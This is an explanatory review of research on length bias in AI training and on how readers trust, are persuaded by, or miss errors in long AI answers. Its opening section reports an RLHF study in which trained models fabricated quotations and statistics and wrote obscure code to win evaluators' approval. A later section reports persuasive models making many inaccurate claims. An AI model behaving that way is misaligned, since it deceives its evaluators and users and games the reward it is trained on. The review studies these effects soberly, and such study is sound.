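If raters miss some errors, training a model on their approval could teach it to make errors that are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten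 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on human ratings for this task, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. They then compared how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after training, using only questions the model got wrong both times.

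| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, when the reward was based on ratings, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance.

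After training, the reading model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Before training, it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

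There is now considerable reason to doubt these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A blog version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, acknowledges that their evidence is not comprehensive. The idea remains plausible, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

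Even if the original results hold, they concern persuasion more than length. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the arguments were longer after training, so the invented quotations may have persuaded evaluators because they sounded authoritative, regardless of how long the arguments were.

### Why a long wrong answer can get a weaker penalty

Models can also learn to write at length when no person or reward model rates the answers. Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems, where software can check the final answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer receives an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group:

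$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of four answers are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each right answer then has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$, so training makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

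The original version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length. Suppose that one of the wrong answers has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The penalty per token is

$$\frac{-1}{100} = -0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-1}{1000} = -0.001$$

Both answers are equally wrong, but training discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. When answers are right, dividing by length encourages each token of the shorter one more strongly. Over many rounds, wrong answers can therefore grow longer while right answers stay short.

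Liu and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Each answer's advantage is then its reward minus the group mean, so every token in the two wrong answers gets the same penalty of $-0.5$. In their experiments, this limited how much longer wrong answers grew, without lowering accuracy. The flaw makes wrong answers longer but doesn't necessarily make them more common. It could make length a stronger warning sign in reasoning traces, although Devic and colleagues found that the link between trace length and error can arise without it.

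### Which way newer reward models lean

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias, and some may have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a right answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the right answer (477). They measured how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

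| Reward model | Short right answer preferred to wrong one | Padded right answer preferred to wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the right answer when the right answer was much longer. The four newer models showed the opposite of this traditional length bias. Padding a right answer made them more likely to prefer a shorter wrong one, and AllenAI's model did so 44% of the time, up from 19%. Training with such a model could reward wrong answers for being short.

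The newer models' bias against wordy mathematics doesn't carry over reliably to ordinary conversation. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the same five reward models on 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended requests. Among answers to the same request, the three Skywork models slightly favoured longer ones, with correlations between length and score of 0.065 to 0.134. AllenAI's model slightly favoured shorter ones, with a correlation of -0.061. The padded mathematics solutions also came from a language model told to make them at least two to three times longer, so the reward models may have penalised clumsy filler more than length itself.

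All five reward models penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the models' accuracy in preferring them to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, wrong answers also usually scored higher without the hedge, although the doubt was justified and should have raised their scores. A reward model can therefore encourage answers that are short, assertive and wrong.

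### Keeping answers short without losing quality

Length bias still affects training in 2026. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for conversation with GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. The average length of its answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The flaw that Liu and colleagues identified may not be responsible, because the GRPO formula in Li and colleagues' paper does not divide by length. The same reward model penalised padded mathematics in the test above, so a test on one kind of task is a poor guide to what a reward model will encourage on another.

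The obvious remedy is to subtract points for length, but this can reward answers for being nearly empty. Suppose a good answer of average length earns 0.6 and a useless answer a tenth as long earns 0.2. If the penalty is half a point for an answer of average length, and smaller in proportion for shorter ones, the good answer ends up with 0.10 and the useless one with 0.15. Li and colleagues multiply instead:

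$$\text{new reward} = \text{reward} \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \cdot \frac{\text{length}}{\text{average length}}}$$

The average covers only the answers to the same prompt, so a hard question can still get a long answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the good answer keeps 0.45 and the useless one 0.19. An answer that scores zero can't gain by being short, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

With this change, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training. Its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, slightly above the 90.6 it reached when its answers doubled in length. Most of the extra words evidently weren't needed for a high score. But a language model assigned these scores by judging quality, so we can't tell from them whether the longer answers contained more false claims.

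The mathematics results do measure correctness. After ordinary GRPO training, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 57.1% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using an average of 11,079 tokens. After training with the new reward, it solved 60.1%, using an average of 7,923 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning lets training concentrate on the steps that matter.

### When a length penalty does harm

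Suppressing length can strengthen other faults, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". The features that reward models score highly tend to be related, so if training penalises one, the language model can still raise its score through another. For instance, a length penalty may lead a model to drop hedges, because hedges add length and already score poorly with reward models.

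Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each setting, then tested the model on TriviaQA, with free-form answers, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | AUROC of confidence | MMLU accuracy |
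|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 0.72 | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 0.71 | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 0.65 | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by only a sixth, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The model also became slightly more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. The penalty caused the damage, since the same training without it left accuracy unchanged from the original model.

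The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. Higher confidence accounted for only 4 of those 19 points, so the idea that the model exchanged length for confidence explains only a small part of the increase. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test directly whether the reward model drove the rise in confidence, or whether the penalty changed how often the model declined to answer. They used one small model, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%.

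Still, this is the clearest case here in which changing how training treats length made a model's facts less accurate, and the change was a penalty on longer answers. The penalty was subtracted from the reward, a method Li and colleagues warn against. They didn't test factual recall or stated confidence, so it is unknown whether multiplying the reward instead would avoid the problem.

A developer who checks only whether a reward model still favours long answers can easily miss this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues tested a correction published by Huang and colleagues that subtracts the average effect of length from each score. Across answers to many open-ended prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system that uses a reward model to choose an answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average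 strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, the answers that AllenAI's reward model picked from 64 candidates were right 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it.

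## Whether readers mistake length for authority

Paid raters often favour long, assertive answers, and models learn to write them. Ordinary readers may have the same bias, and it can harm them more because they act on what they read. If people believe long answers more readily, a long wrong answer will do more harm than a short wrong one, even if long answers are no less accurate overall.

Researchers have studied whether readers mistake length for authority by measuring trust, preference, persuasion and error detection, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how likely a reader thinks an answer is to be right. Preference is which of two answers the reader would rather have, and persuasion is how far the reader's own opinion moves. Error detection is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Someone who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right has high trust but detects no errors.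 A reader who is persuaded hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the answer may be true.

### Longer explanations and more confident readers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) is the most direct test of whether length affects trust. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the exam answers, much like a user asking about an unfamiliar subject.

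The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants. They chose questions on which this confidence ranged from low to high.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers were also much too confident on the exam questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do reliably better.

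The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected the model's usual accuracy would have trusted it too much. This doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied certainty and length separately. Each explanation contained "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in one of three lengths. The briefest version gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty, with a median of nine words. Depending on the model, the median was 24 to 34 words for the short explanations and 64 to 115 for the long ones.

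Readers were more confident when given a short explanation than when given none, and more confident still when given a long one. Long explanations did not help them detect errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Both scores were probably low partly because the researchers assigned phrases about certainty without regard to whether the answer was right. Readers took these phrases seriously, so "I am sure" raised their trust in many wrong answers.

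The long explanations also gave more reasons, so they weren't just padded versions of the short ones. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is velocity. The short, confident explanation included the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. The long one correctly stated that the carts move together and that momentum is conserved, and explained why some other options were wrong. A reader would be right to find it more convincing. The experiment therefore shows that longer explanations raised trust without improving error detection, but it doesn't show that readers respond to word count alone.

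A 2023 experiment by Goldberg and colleagues on reviews of scientific papers provides better evidence about padding. As Steyvers and colleagues describe it, people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information as shorter ones.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that their participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They cite a 1984 paper by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo on how people respond to the number and quality of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments themselves, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on simple cues such as the number of arguments. People tend to rely on these cues when a subject matters little to them or when they can't judge the arguments. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rare drug has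 good reason to read closely, but may still be unable to tell a sound argument from a bad one.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers did respond sensibly to doubt. They trusted answers containing "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence.

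They simulated this with data from the second experiment, keeping only the estimates where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" explanations when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" ones in between. The table compares the results with those for default explanations. Lower calibration error is better.

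| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

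Matched wording closed roughly 35% to 65% of the gap in AUROC between readers and models. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds that worked best on these same data, so the gains are somewhat overstated. But the average AUROC for GPT-3.5 across all the thresholds they tried was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for default explanations. They found similar gains in another experiment, with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

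This remedy is limited by the accuracy of the model's own confidence, so some wrong answers will still sound certain. A developer would also need access to that confidence as a probability and would have to have the model write its explanation to match.

Better judgement of the model's answers didn't improve participants' own. Participants chose an answer to each exam question after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy, because they had only their own knowledge to rely on. A warning is more useful in ordinary use, where a reader who doubts an answer can look it up.

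### Detail and confidence as separate influences

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined how detail and confident wording affect persuasion. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment with 304 participants. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response.

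A response with little detail had one fact and one citation. A detailed one had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. The wording was either hedged ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

| Change in the response | Extra movement toward the AI's position | Odds of switching sides |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | 3.7 points | 2.4 times as high |
| Neutral wording instead of hedged | 5.8 points | 2.1 times as high |
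| Emphatic wording instead of hedged | 3.4 points | No reliable change |

These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences, such as how strongly a person held the original view. The paper's unadjusted averages for low and high detail are both 11.6 points, which looks like a misprint.

Detail persuaded people whether or not the wording was emphatic. Plain statements were at least as persuasive as emphatic ones, so a model doesn't need words like "undoubtedly" to persuade readers. People also changed their views more if their initial opinion was weak, as it often is when someone asks about an unfamiliar subject.

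However, this experiment doesn't show that detail misleads people. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and participants' accuracy on them rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. The detailed responses also offered more evidence, which is a reasonable basis for changing one's mind. To learn whether detail makes errors harder to spot, researchers have to include wrong answers.

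### Whether a medium length helps readers find errors

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), a workshop paper, reports a very small experiment in which 24 professionals judged 15 GPT-5 outputs on critical-thinking problems, such as whether a statement depended on a given assumption. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch.

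The researchers sorted the outputs into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged them correctly.

| Length | Accepted right outputs | Accepted wrong outputs | Caught wrong outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |

Participants caught wrong outputs most often when the outputs were of medium length. With short outputs, they accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so their judgments did not help identify errors.

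These results are too uncertain to justify recommending a particular length. The three groups had only seven wrong outputs between them, or two or three each on average, so one unusually obvious contradiction could have produced much of the advantage. The researchers didn't write the same output at three lengths, so the groups also differed in content. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions but apparently not between participants, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the interval for medium length overlaps the other two. The "long" outputs had at most 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

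A larger experiment suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

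Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or missing. A longer answer can therefore make an error easier to find if the added text gives the reader something to check. It can also discourage checking, since people who saw an explanation, links or both were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

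Contradictions help only if readers notice and act on them. Some participants in Friedman and colleagues' study remarked that the reasoning looked sound but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Even so, people accepted most of the wrong conclusions, whether the outputs were short or long.

### ChatGPT's programming answers in 2023

In a 2023 study, programmers missed many of ChatGPT's errors even though they could run the code. The study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, used 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. It compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, with those the askers had accepted. Models have improved so much since that the error rates are only of historical interest, but the study is unusual in measuring padding, errors and readers' reactions together.

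ChatGPT's answers contained an error 52% of the time and were verbose 77% of the time. The researchers classed an answer as verbose if it repeated itself or the question, included irrelevant material, or gave background that the reader didn't need. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214, although the human answers varied much more in length.

Across topics, verbosity was not a useful sign of error. On popular questions, 84% of the answers were verbose and 45% contained an error. On the least popular ones, 72% were verbose and 58% contained an error. Answers to questions from before ChatGPT's release were also more verbose and less often wrong than answers to newer questions. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the model had learned more about popular topics and so added more detail. The study doesn't report whether verbose answers were more often wrong within each group.

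The researchers then showed pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, to 12 programmers, most of them students. Each programmer had 20 minutes and assessed about five pairs. They could run the code and read documentation, but couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 attributed such mistakes to ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise.

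The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Some liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organised style, and one said that "it feels like it's trying to teach me something". Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so a random choice among its answers would have been wrong about 63% of the time. Still, the programmers' preferences did not help them avoid errors.

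On average, the participants rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. They rated the two about equally for comprehensiveness. They could therefore tell that ChatGPT was less accurate overall and still miss many of its individual errors. With only 12 people and eight questions, all these figures are rough.

### When readers know the writer is an AI

The programmers recognised which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time. Knowing that an AI is the source can affect how confident an answer seems. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 people each. Participants watched humans and AI systems make choices and rated how confident each one seemed.

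The preprint *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* reports that observers thought an AI was more confident than a human even when the two behaved identically. The effect appeared in visual and general-knowledge tasks, was smaller in emotion categorisation, and depended partly on what people already believed about the AI's abilities. The experiments compared choices and response times, not passages of text, so they don't show that a written answer sounds more confident under an AI's name. But they suggest that some of a chatbot's apparent confidence could come from readers' expectations rather than its wording.

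A text can seem confident without being trusted. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which people rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. It also cites evidence that people find AI-written arguments less convincing once they learn the source. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. People may therefore rate an argument as less convincing because an AI wrote it and still change their minds as much.

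### Persuasion by the number of claims

The largest experiments on persuasion found that models changed more minds when they made more factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 models, which used one of several strategies to try to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

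Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values was less effective. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were less reliable. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it averaged fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. By these figures, a typical conversation with the instruction to use facts had at least twice as many accurate claims but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

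The loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI models and people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, changed opinions. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. Even after 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

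The researchers then limited the AI to about the length and speed of a human debater, and its advantage disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, and found that the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. Padding alone may therefore persuade people less than an answer full of specific claims, though the researchers did not test this directly. They offer several possible reasons why claims persuade, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little support, a larger number of claims may be more likely to include one that appeals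 to the reader, or people may take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as in Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route to persuasion.

The effects also faded among people who took part again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still larger than that of the human persuaders, which was no longer detectable.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. Many participants probably had little way to check a claim during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, especially when the next message could contain several more.
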